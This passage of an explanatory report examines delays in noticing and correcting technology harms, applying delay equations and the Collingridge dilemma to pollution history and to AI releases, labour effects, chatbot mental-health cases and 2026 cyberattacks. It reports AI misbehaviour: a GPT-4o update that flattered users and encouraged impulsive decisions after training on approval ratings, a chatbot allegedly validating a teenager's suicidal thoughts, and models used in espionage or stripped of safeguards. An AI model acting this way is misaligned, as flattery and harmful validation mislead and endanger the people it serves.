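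The most serious challenge to these growth factors comes from work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80 percent success. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own measure for its research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work lagged by a constant factor of 33, it would reach any given horizon about 18 months later but grow just as fast, so the growth factors would stay the same. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied. If that continues, real-world capability would grow much less than tenfold during a year's delay. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but measurements of real work are the right kind of evidence, because harm comes from what AI does outside a test.

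The pace may also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. An earlier 2026 analysis of METR's data, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate is still about tenfold. Even if growth returned to threefold a year, time horizons would increase ninefold during a two-year delay.

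Growth that outpaces the response does not always lead to harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that existing restrictions may already cover a new system, and that developers can delay deploying it until safeguards are ready. Repeated lag becomes worrying when companies deploy important changes before anyone can assess or limit their effects.

### When patience stops helping

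The car dealer steadied her inventory by correcting shortages more gently. She could be patient because a shortage of 30 cars did not turn into 60 by itself, and she could sell a surplus later. If a problem grows in proportion to its size, a correction can be too gentle as well as too strong.

The delay equation shows this once it includes growth. Let $x$ again be the gap between a stock and its target, and suppose that left alone the gap grows at rate $g$:

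$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g\,x(t) - k\,x(t-\tau), \qquad g = \frac{\ln 2}{d}$$

As before, $k$ is the strength of the correction and $\tau$ is the delay before it takes effect. The correction now fails if $k$ is below $g$, because the gap grows faster than people correct it. It still fails if $k$ is too large, because the swings grow.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the growth rate $g$ is about 19 percent a month. If the delay is two months, correcting between 19 and 67 percent of the gap per month will bring the gap under control. If the delay is four months, the range narrows to between 19 and 28 percent. Without growth, any correction below 39 percent a month, however small, would work with a four-month delay.

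Past a certain delay, no value of $k$ works at all. At the upper bound the gap swings at a constant size, which requires $g = k\cos(\omega\tau)$ and $\omega = k\sin(\omega\tau)$, where $\omega$ sets the speed of the cycle. The two bounds meet when $k$ falls to $g$. The cycle is then so slow that $\sin(\omega\tau)$ is almost equal to $\omega\tau$, and the second condition becomes $k\tau = 1$. Since $k = g$, the longest workable delay is

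$$\tau = \frac{1}{g} = \frac{d}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,d$$

For a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about 5.2 months.

This limit applies to people who react only to the old gap. Someone who allows for growth and for corrections already on their way can cope with a longer delay, but she has to forecast the gap over the whole delay, and any error in her starting figure also grows by a factor of $2^{T/d}$. With a two-year delay and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the error becomes about a hundred times larger.

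Erosion makes waiting even more dangerous. The dealer could undo a mistake within weeks, but nobody can bring back an extinct species. AI harms are likely to include both reversible and permanent ones. A company can switch off a faulty chatbot feature on its own servers, so it may be sensible to wait briefly and see how serious the fault is. But it cannot recall a model that strangers have already downloaded and copied. Waiting is therefore most dangerous when the harm grows exponentially and leaves permanent damage.

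### PCBs, groundwater, ozone and asbestos

For some kinds of pollution, both the cause and the response can be dated. For PCBs, 37 years passed between first production and Jensen's discovery. Industry made about two million tons in total, and users dumped them in landfills, in sewers and along roads. *Limits to Growth* cites a 1989 estimate that 30 percent of all PCBs ever made had already escaped into the environment. Only 1 percent had reached the oceans. The other 29 percent was spread through soils, rivers and lakes, and would keep entering living creatures for decades.

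Finding PCBs was only part of noticing their harm. They become more concentrated at each step up the food chain, and the name covers 209 related compounds that may have different effects. Researchers were slow to recognise that some disrupt hormones. PCBs are good evidence for long perception delays and lasting damage, but weaker evidence for exponential growth, because a long-lived chemical can build up even if factories make the same amount every year.

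Damage can continue long after a ban. From the 1960s until 1990, Dutch farmers treated potato and flower-bulb fields with a soil disinfectant that contained a very persistent impurity. After the ban, concentrations in the upper soil fell quickly, but the chemical was still sinking towards the groundwater. In 1991, researchers calculated that it would not peak there until about 2020. For one area, they expected contamination of up to 50 times the European drinking water standard, lasting at least a century. If these calculations were right, an official who tested only the topsoil could have declared the problem solved about thirty years before it peaked.

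Ozone is a more hopeful case, despite the lag of 10 to 15 years before chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) begin to do damage. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned from theory that CFCs would harm the ozone layer. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production. Sawin (2004), in an essay about *Limits to Growth*, already listed a stabilising ozone layer among the good news, but scientists don't expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

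The world overshot with CFCs, but the ozone layer is healing, perhaps partly because CFC use doubled so few times during the lag. If it grew at 7 percent a year, for example, it would double every ten years, and a lag of 10 to 15 years would let it grow by a factor of 2 to 2.8. AI time horizons grow by the same factor in 3.6 to 5.4 months. At that rate, even a response as fast as the ozone treaty, which took two years from discovery to agreement, would leave governments dealing with models whose horizons were 100 times as long.

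Asbestos shows that noticing a harm early is not enough to prevent it. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 report by the European Environment Agency, traces the warnings back to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane described how asbestos dust harmed workers. Britain introduced its first asbestos dust regulations in 1931 and banned the last type in common use in 1999. Most of that century was response delay rather than perception delay, at least for lung disease in factories. Cancers from asbestos can take decades to appear, so people are still dying from exposure that happened long before the ban. But the agency chose hazards that had turned out to be real, so we can't use its cases to estimate how often early warnings are false alarms.

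### Do prices and inventions react faster?

Economists objected to World3 from the start. Scarcity raises prices, and higher prices lead people to use less, search for new supplies and invent substitutes. These changes can begin long before a resource runs out, even if no government has noticed a problem. In the terms of *Limits to Growth*, prices are a balancing loop with a short delay, and invention raises the limit.

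For oil, the record has largely supported this objection. Meadows and colleagues acknowledge that known fossil fuel reserves rose relative to production between 1970 and 2000, because companies discovered new fields and revised their estimates of old ones. In 2004 they still expected oil production to peak, probably within a decade. In 2024 the world produced more oil than it had in 2004.

Meadows and colleagues reply that World3 already contains markets and technology. In the model, markets direct investment to competing needs almost without delay, and farmers and manufacturers adopt some improvements automatically. Most runs still overshoot and collapse. The general reasons they give are that markets and technology serve whatever goals a society has, including short-term ones, and that both take money, energy and labour away from other uses. In one run with a wide range of new technologies,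 industrial output begins to decline around 2040 because the economy can no longer afford them all.

That reply depends heavily on how fast and cheap one expects invention to be. In another run, *Limits to Growth* makes technology unlimited, free and almost instantaneous. By 2080, industry produces 30 times as much as in 2000, while pollution falls to an eighth of its earlier level. The book calls this an impossible utopia, but the result shows that running the model can't settle the dispute, because a critic who expects cheap substitutes will put in different numbers and get a different result.

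Prices also react quickly only to costs that somebody pays. An oil company loses money when its wells run dry, but CFC manufacturers didn't have to pay for the damage as the ozone layer thinned. AI companies pay for chips and electricity, so prices can restrain their use of both. They pay for harm to other people mainly if a court, an insurer or a government makes them, and each of those has its own delays. Invention could do more to help if defences improved as fast as the dangers, because the limit would then rise with the thing that is growing.

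## What is the Collingridge dilemma?

In the delay equation, a correction of a given strength is as easy to make in the fifth year as in the first. David Collingridge thought this was rarely true of technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), quoted by Genus and Stirling, he warned that by the time a technology's harmful consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

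Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the two halves of the dilemma. To avoid a harm, people must know that a technology causes it or will cause it, and they must be able to change the technology. Early on, they lack this knowledge because the effects depend on how people will use the technology, and few people use it yet. By the time they know, the technology has become entrenched, meaning that it gets harder to change as people, firms and rules come to depend on it.

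### The motor car in 1908

Collingridge uses the car as an example. In 1908, he argued, people could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have foreseen how it would affect the air, oil supplies or social life. Those effects are easy to see today, but changing the car now requires many other changes too.

The British parliamentary record from that year only partly fits this account. Hansard (1908) reports a House of Lords debate in July, when Britain had about 60,000 cars and 40,000 motorcycles. The main complaint was dust, which smothered people living beside the roads and ruined a market gardener's produce. But some of the lasting harm was already visible. One peer had found newspaper reports from 1907 of 932 motor accidents, which killed 215 people.

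Change was also harder than Collingridge's example suggests. So many motorists ignored the 20-mile-an-hour speed limit that the same peer thought it impossible to enforce on open roads. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, warned that drastic legislation would hurt many workers and a large amount of capital. A Royal Commission had reported two years earlier, but the government still had no bill. The example works best for harms that appear only at scale, such as smog, which 60,000 cars spread across a country would hardly produce.

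### How a technology becomes entrenched

Entrenchment often begins with costs that can't be recovered. Suppose a company can build either of two power stations. The dirtier one would cost $60 million a year to run and the cleaner one $50 million, and either would add $30 million a year in construction debt. Before building, the cleaner station is cheaper, at $80 million a year against $90 million. Once the dirtier station exists, the company owes the debt on it whether or not it runs the station. The company therefore keeps it, because running it costs $60 million a year, while building and running the cleaner one would cost $80 million.

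Users then arrange their lives around the technology. A family that bought a house 20 miles from the nearest job because they could drive to work can't easily give up the car. Collingridge described a similar reinforcing loop in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners feared shortages more than surpluses, so they made high forecasts of demand and expanded supply to match. Consumers adjusted by using more energy, which made the forecasts look right. Investing in efficiency or in smaller, local generators then seemed riskier than expanding supply as before.

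Other technologies also grow up around the original one. Cars led to filling stations, motorways and out-of-town shops, all designed for the cars of the time. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares a technology entangled with others in this way to a train on a track.

By then many people have something to lose, and they organise. The peer who complained of dust in 1908 already thought that motorists had "every possible social and financial influence behind them", while people living by the road were defenceless. Collingridge also worried about experts who depend on an industry or dominate a field. In the 1930s, one leading authority's findings determined a limit for safe exposure to lead that turned out to be wrong. Entrenchment can delay knowledge as well as change, because the people with most to lose often pay for the research.

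*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process in AI systems for policing, credit scoring and welfare, which become hard to examine or alter once institutions have built them into their work. They can still be challenged, as in 2020, when a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights.

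### A lever that weakens

The managers in Forrester's studies learned of changes late, but the delay didn't reduce their ability to respond. The car dealer can raise or cut her orders as easily on day 40 as on day 5. In Collingridge's case, the technology becomes harder to control before people learn of its harms.

A variation on the delay equation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the gap $x$ between a harm and its acceptable level stays constant until people begin to correct it. Once they begin, their corrections take effect at once, but the fraction of the gap they can remove per year halves with every year since the technology's release:

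$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k_0\,2^{-t}\,x$$

Here $k_0$ is the strength of the lever at release. If people begin $s$ years after release, the share of the gap that remains, however long they keep trying, is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{k_0}{\ln 2}\,2^{-s}\right)$$

With $k_0 = 1$ per year, starting at release permanently leaves 24 percent of the gap. Starting two years after release leaves 70 percent, and starting four years after leaves 91 percent. If the lever had kept its strength, starting four years late would only have delayed closing the gap by four years.

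A late correction at full strength tends to overshoot and swing back. If the power to correct weakens over time, the system can instead settle in the wrong place and stay there, with no swings to show that something has gone wrong. The dealer's solution of correcting more gently would also backfire, because each year of gentle correction would leave less power to correct. Entrenchment makes it harder to get back below a limit, whereas erosion lowers the limit itself.

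### When is there time to act?

The dilemma can be drawn as two curves that rise over time, one for what people know about a technology's harm and one for how difficult and expensive the technology is to change. People have time to act if they learn enough to justify a change before it becomes too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile.

Comparing the curves requires a common scale. Let $H$ be the value of the harm that a change would prevent if people's suspicions are correct, $p$ the probability that they are correct, and $C$ the cost of the change. The change is worth making if

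$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

As the cost of change rises, people need to be more confident before they act. In this invented example, $H$ is $100 million and the cost doubles every year.

| Years after release | Cost of change | Confidence needed | Confidence people have | Confidence if the evidence comes a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | 2% | 1% | under 1% |
| 1 | $4 million | 4% | 2% | 1% |
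| 2 | $8 million | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | $16 million | 16% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | $32 million | 32% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | $64 million | 64% | 80% | 60% |
| 6 | $128 million | more than 100% | 95% | 80% |

The window opens during the third year and closes about three years later, during the sixth. The response and delivery delays also have to fit into that time. If the same evidence came one year later, the window would never open, because confidence would always be below the level the cost required. If entrenchment were slower, with the cost doubling every two years instead of every year, the window would open in the second year and stay open until about the eleventh.

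The window can stay open, because harm often grows with use. If $H$ doubled as fast as $C$, the confidence needed would stay at 2 percent. The dilemma is most severe when the cost of changing a technology grows faster than the harm the change would prevent.

Collingridge would have objected to the probabilities in this table. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that people always make mistakes, and he believed that early in a technology's life they can't even list the possible outcomes, let alone say how likely each is. The evidence dilemma is about how to decide with so little evidence. Collingridge's answer was to make technologies easier to change, because he did not expect forecasts to improve enough.

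### Choices that are easy to correct

According to Genus and Stirling, many scholars cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of Collingridge's work. Most of that work is about what to do about the dilemma, and his main advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He defined these as decisions in which people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does only small damage that they can also undo quickly and cheaply.

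He studied technologies that failed this test, including nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. They took a long time to build, came in large units, required a lot of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure. These features can make a technology cheaper to run if the decision to build it was right, but they make a mistake slow and expensive to correct. He recommended small steps, several competing options, low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, and a continuing search for errors after a decision, including errors in technologies that are already entrenched.

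Flexibility usually costs extra. Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity. One large power station would cost $1 billion. Ten small ones, built one a year, would cost $120 million each, or $1.2 billion in total. If the forecast is right, the region pays $200 million more for flexibility. But if after three years the region finds it needs only 300 megawatts, it can stop after three small stations, having spent $360 million instead of committing $1 billion to the large one.

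Croy's main objection is that nobody can tell early on whether this extra cost is worth paying. In the example, the small stations are the better choice on average if the chance of low demand is above about 24 percent, but a planner who can't predict demand doesn't know that chance. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, either. Croy argues that if people are as ignorant as Collingridge says, they have no more reason to choose the flexible path than any other.

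Collingridge was partly right that people can judge flexibility from the technology itself, without knowing how the world will treat it. A station that takes ten years to build is harder to reverse than one that takes a year, whatever goes wrong. But Croy is right that deciding how much to give up for flexibility also requires some idea of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. He suggests a more modest rule, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct. He also points out that speed may matter more than flexibility when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment.

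### How much can people foresee?

Croy also thinks the choice between early ignorance and late knowledge is too stark. Most technologies resemble something older, so people can predict some of their effects. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Liebert and Schmidt add that Collingridge never made it very clear what counts as "early" or "late".

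Sometimes people foresee a harm and go ahead anyway. Collingridge lists lead in petrol among the problems that nobody could have anticipated in 1908, but companies began selling leaded petrol widely only in the 1920s. According to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*, Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on lead, warned a conference in Washington in May 1925 that lead sooner or later poisons someone even under the strictest supervision. Frank Howard, of the company that sold the additive, called leaded petrol a "gift of God". Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts gave warnings that year, yet the phase-out did not begin until the 1970s. Society had a serious warning when leaded petrol was new and presumably still fairly easy to stop, so a lack of information can't explain most of the half-century delay.

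Even a good forecast may judge a technology by standards that later change, because a technology can change what people value as well as what they do. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied how people gave privacy new meanings in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and display. If people get used to being filmed, a survey ten years later may find few complaints, and it would be hard to tell whether the harm had disappeared or people had just stopped objecting to it. Kudina and Verbeek recommend modest forecasts based on watching such changes as they begin.

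### Who is in control?

Another criticism is that Collingridge treated technology as something that develops by itself, outside society, until someone tries to steer it. Liebert and Schmidt find this assumption in how the dilemma pictures the controller, usually as a politician or an authority. Researchers, funders and companies make choices throughout a technology's development, so they can steer it without waiting for a government. Collingridge replied to a similar criticism in 1985 that the story of a technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. His account of entrenchment supports this reply, since it describes investors, users and experts as doing most of the entrenching.

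If people create the dilemma, they can also make it better or worse. Eguiluz and colleagues take this view of AI and present the EU's AI Act as a way to act early but flexibly. The Act may work that way, but its core requirements for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so it is too soon to use it as evidence. Shen's *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* describes governments making the dilemma worse. States that see AI as a contest adopt export controls and other security measures, which make it harder for them to learn from each other's rules. Collingridge also listed competition as an obstacle, because rivals may all try to improve the same technology instead of exploring alternatives.

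A harder question is who should make the choices. Collingridge, who wanted outsiders to have more say, wrote in 1992 that good trial and error requires groups that share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling object that he didn't explain how to identify the people affected or how to give them real influence over powerful interests. Groups with vetoes would also need time to negotiate, which would lengthen the response delay. His preference for small steps fits poorly with problems such as climate change, which seem to need large, fast changes, although many small steps can add up.

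### The pacing problem

Writers often equate the Collingridge dilemma with the pacing problem, which is the lag of law behind technology. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, does so when it describes how cryptocurrencies spread faster than the rules for them. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) keep the two separate in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They say the pacing problem, for which they cite a 2011 book edited by the legal scholar Gary Marchant and others, makes the dilemma worse.

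A parliament that could pass and enforce a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology was released, the parliament wouldn't know what to forbid, and by the time it did, millions of people might depend on the technology. The pacing problem can also occur without the dilemma. Even if everyone knows that a product is dangerous and cheap to fix, a slow parliament may take years to require the fix.

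Faster lawmaking is therefore a good answer to the pacing problem but only a partial one to the dilemma. It could do damage if the early law is wrong, because laws also become hard to change once companies have bought equipment to comply with them and officials have built careers on enforcing them. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed rules for a new technology can write early assumptions into law and make them hard to revise.

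### Published weights and hosted models

According to the Just Security essay *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, most governments have concentrated on predicting AI's harms, although Collingridge saw more promise in keeping decisions reversible. The essay adds that reversing a decision doesn't help once the technology has spread beyond control. Whether an AI model can spread this way depends largely on how the company releases it.

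A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that largely determine how it behaves. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests over the internet, so the company can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and began to withdraw the update within days.

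If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, run it and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the company can publish a safer version, but it can't delete the old copies or make people switch. On the graph of the two curves, the difficulty of a full recall jumps on the day of publication to the point where a recall is impossible. Only tests done before that day can inform the decision to publish.

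After a model's weights are published, a government can still forbid businesses to use the model or require websites to stop distributing it, which may reduce the harm without ending it. Publication also has benefits that Collingridge would have recognised. Outside researchers can examine the model closely, so they may find its faults sooner, and users don't depend on one supplier. A model with modest abilities may never do enough harm to need recalling. The case for keeping weights private is therefore strongest for models that could do severe damage before anyone understood them.

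Hosted models can also become entrenched, though more slowly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company gave paying customers the older model back. Removing GPT-4o was technically easy, but some people had come to rely on it. A hospital or bank that has built its procedures around a model would have stronger reasons to resist a change. Also, only the company can change a hosted model in a day. A regulator that wants a change the company doesn't want must still go through its own response and delivery delays.

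A hosted model stays easy to correct only as long as its developer can keep others from copying its weights. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them online about a week later.

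## How long does it take to notice harm from AI?

Collingridge's window for action opens only once people have enough evidence to justify a change. With AI, getting that evidence has taken very different amounts of time. OpenAI took about two days to see that an update had made its chatbot too flattering, but more than three years after ChatGPT's release, economists still disagreed about whether AI had cost young people jobs.

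Companies rarely disclose when a model gained an ability, so the intervals below start at public release where there is a release date. This makes them too short by an unknown amount. Each interval ends when the people in charge had evidence reliable enough to publish or act on.

### Chatbots and mental health

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four months later, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and drawn him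 away from his family. A week later, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and other changes within 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025).

Before OpenAI published its first figures on 27 October 2025, nobody outside the company could tell whether such cases were rare or common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that a partly overlapping 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.07 percent is about 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million.

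Even with the conversations on its own servers, OpenAI found such rare events hard to count. If 700 of every million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, an automated detector that caught 90 percent of them but wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. Reducing false alarms to 0.1 percent would cut the total flagged from about 10,600 to about 1,600, even though the number of people showing signs would be the same. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its numbers considerably.

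The signs are also rarely obvious in a single message. OpenAI describes them as subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversations. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. Tests of single replies would miss this problem. Clinicians also don't always agree on what a good reply looks like. Those who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time.

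But part of the delay came from not testing for harm. OpenAI had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests only in October 2025. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it was still working on better benchmarks for distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). On a later test of more than 1,000 mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 responded acceptably in 27 percent and the October version in 92 percent. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so ordinary users got bad replies much less often. Still, running the same test before launch could have exposed the weakness.

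The figures can't show how much distress ChatGPT caused. About 5 percent of American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, and some people may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. The chatbot may also help some of them. OpenAI reported a 65 to 80 percent reduction in unsatisfactory responses, but that doesn't show whether the people reading the responses fared better.

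State legislators acted before they had any of these figures. In May 2025, New York adopted a law requiring operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them regularly that they are not talking to a human. It took effect that November. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. On 13 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates, California's governor signed SB 243, a companion chatbot law that Setzer's mother had campaigned for. The law, which has applied since January 2026, includes similar duties and extra protections for children, and lets injured users sue.

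The perception delay depends on how much evidence people demand. Anyone who wanted to know how common the problem was had to wait almost three years. A few well-documented deaths were enough for California, which acted twelve months after the Setzer lawsuit.

### A flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a pattern that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

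OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic model update passed the company's pre-release checks. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some of the experts who talked to it felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's guidelines discouraged such behaviour. It trusted the positive results over the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

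The trial with users was badly suited to catching the problem. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating, so a model trained to win approval was likely to do well. Testing each change separately might not have helped, because OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the sycophancy.

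OpenAI noticed the problem quickly partly because the change was sudden. Everyone got the new model within about a day and could compare it with the one they had used earlier that week. If the company had made its model slightly more flattering every month, no single change would have stood out.

The two days also measure only how long OpenAI took to notice the model's behaviour, not its effect on people. OpenAI's first figures on emotional attachment came six months later. The company admitted in its account that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Its tests had not kept up with how people used the product, which can change even if the model stays the same.

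### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the most prominent payroll study of AI and young workers, appeared on 26 August 2025, almost 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. After allowing for shocks affecting whole firms, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

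A company can stop hiring graduates without dismissing anyone, so there may be no layoffs for a newspaper or an employment office to notice, and the loss has no clear date. Tasks can also move to AI without changing the employment statistics, as in Liu's warehouse, and few companies have to report which office tasks they have handed over.

Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to rule out these other causes, for instance by comparing workers within the same firm, but a firm can cut junior jobs first for reasons unrelated to AI.

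Studies of broader groups found little or no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. In October 2025, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the US labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release.

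These findings conflict less than they appear to. If young workers in exposed occupations were 2 percent of all employees, a 13 percent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about a quarter of a percent. A study of the whole economy could easily miss this, although it would matter a lot to those workers. The Danish data also ended in 2024 and came from a country with different labour laws.

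In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic reported in *Labor market impacts of AI* that unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers since late 2022. They also found signs that companies had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but the result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic sells AI, so it may have an interest in finding little harm, but its results are compatible with the Stanford study. The evidence justifies watching young workers closely, though it is too weak to establish how much of their trouble comes from AI.

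### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Japan noticed a surge in data breaches much faster, because companies there must report a breach of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June 2026, and more from July. It received 303 in September (Xinhua, *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April*, 2026) and 830 in the first 16 days of October, a rise from about 10 reports a day to about 52.

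*Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026) reported the totals on 30 October, two weeks after the count ended. The commission had never released preliminary figures on breaches before. A duty to report informs the regulator, but others learn of the information quickly only if the regulator adds it up and publishes it.

Politicians were alarmed even without the totals. *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the ruling party's talk of "a state of emergency in cyber space" on 12 October. The totals showed the scale of the problem, with 2,094 incidents in six and a half months, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. On the day they appeared in the news, the government's chief spokesman promised a package of emergency measures.

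The reporting deadline starts when a company discovers a breach. If an intruder goes unnoticed for six months, a company that meets a five-day deadline still reports the breach about six months after it began. The 830 reports may represent far fewer attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. But the figures also leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so they can miss attacks on those companies.

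The reports also do not establish that AI was responsible. *Double Trouble* describes many of the breaches only as "thought to be" the work of attackers using AI, and a stolen customer database looks much the same whether a person or an AI found the way in. The duty to report helped people notice harm sooner but did much less to speed up agreement on its cause.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

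The authorities took one to four months to notice the surge, depending on whether one counts from Japan's first increase in July or its jump in October. They had known for longer that AI could help carry out cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, described growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks.

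### Harm spread over many people

Japan's rule works because a company discovers a data breach on a particular day and can usually estimate how many people it affects. Distress among chatbot users, by contrast, builds up over many conversations, each of which may not look serious on its own.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents authorities should pass on to other countries, then applied them to ten incidents. An AI-assisted espionage campaign, which was sudden and severe, qualified at once. Psychological harm from chatbots qualified only because one criterion let the researchers group many small incidents with a common cause. Their severity scale also fitted this harm badly, because it had no suitable description of distress or emotional dependence.

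Existing laws mostly lack a rule for grouping incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets one of its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Gomez and colleagues interpret this to mean that harm spread over many separate users could stay below this threshold indefinitely. They also note that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, so near misses often go unreported.

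National statistics are too coarse to show whether chatbots contribute to suicides. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year, and the number rose by about 2,200 between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If chatbots contributed to 500 deaths a year, to take an invented figure, researchers could not distinguish that effect from ordinary changes in the national total.

Investigators also struggle to establish the cause. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody can determine whether the harm in a single conversation would have happened without the AI. Researchers could answer the question better for a whole population by comparing similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, but they would need data held mainly by the companies.

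The companies also measure different things. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that the model distorts a person's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, with the share rising between late 2024 and late 2025. These results can't be added to OpenAI's figures or compared with them. Gomez and colleagues use OpenAI's data to count about 500,000 weekly users with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but that number covers only psychosis and mania. Including suicidal planning would more than double it.

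### Incident databases and the press

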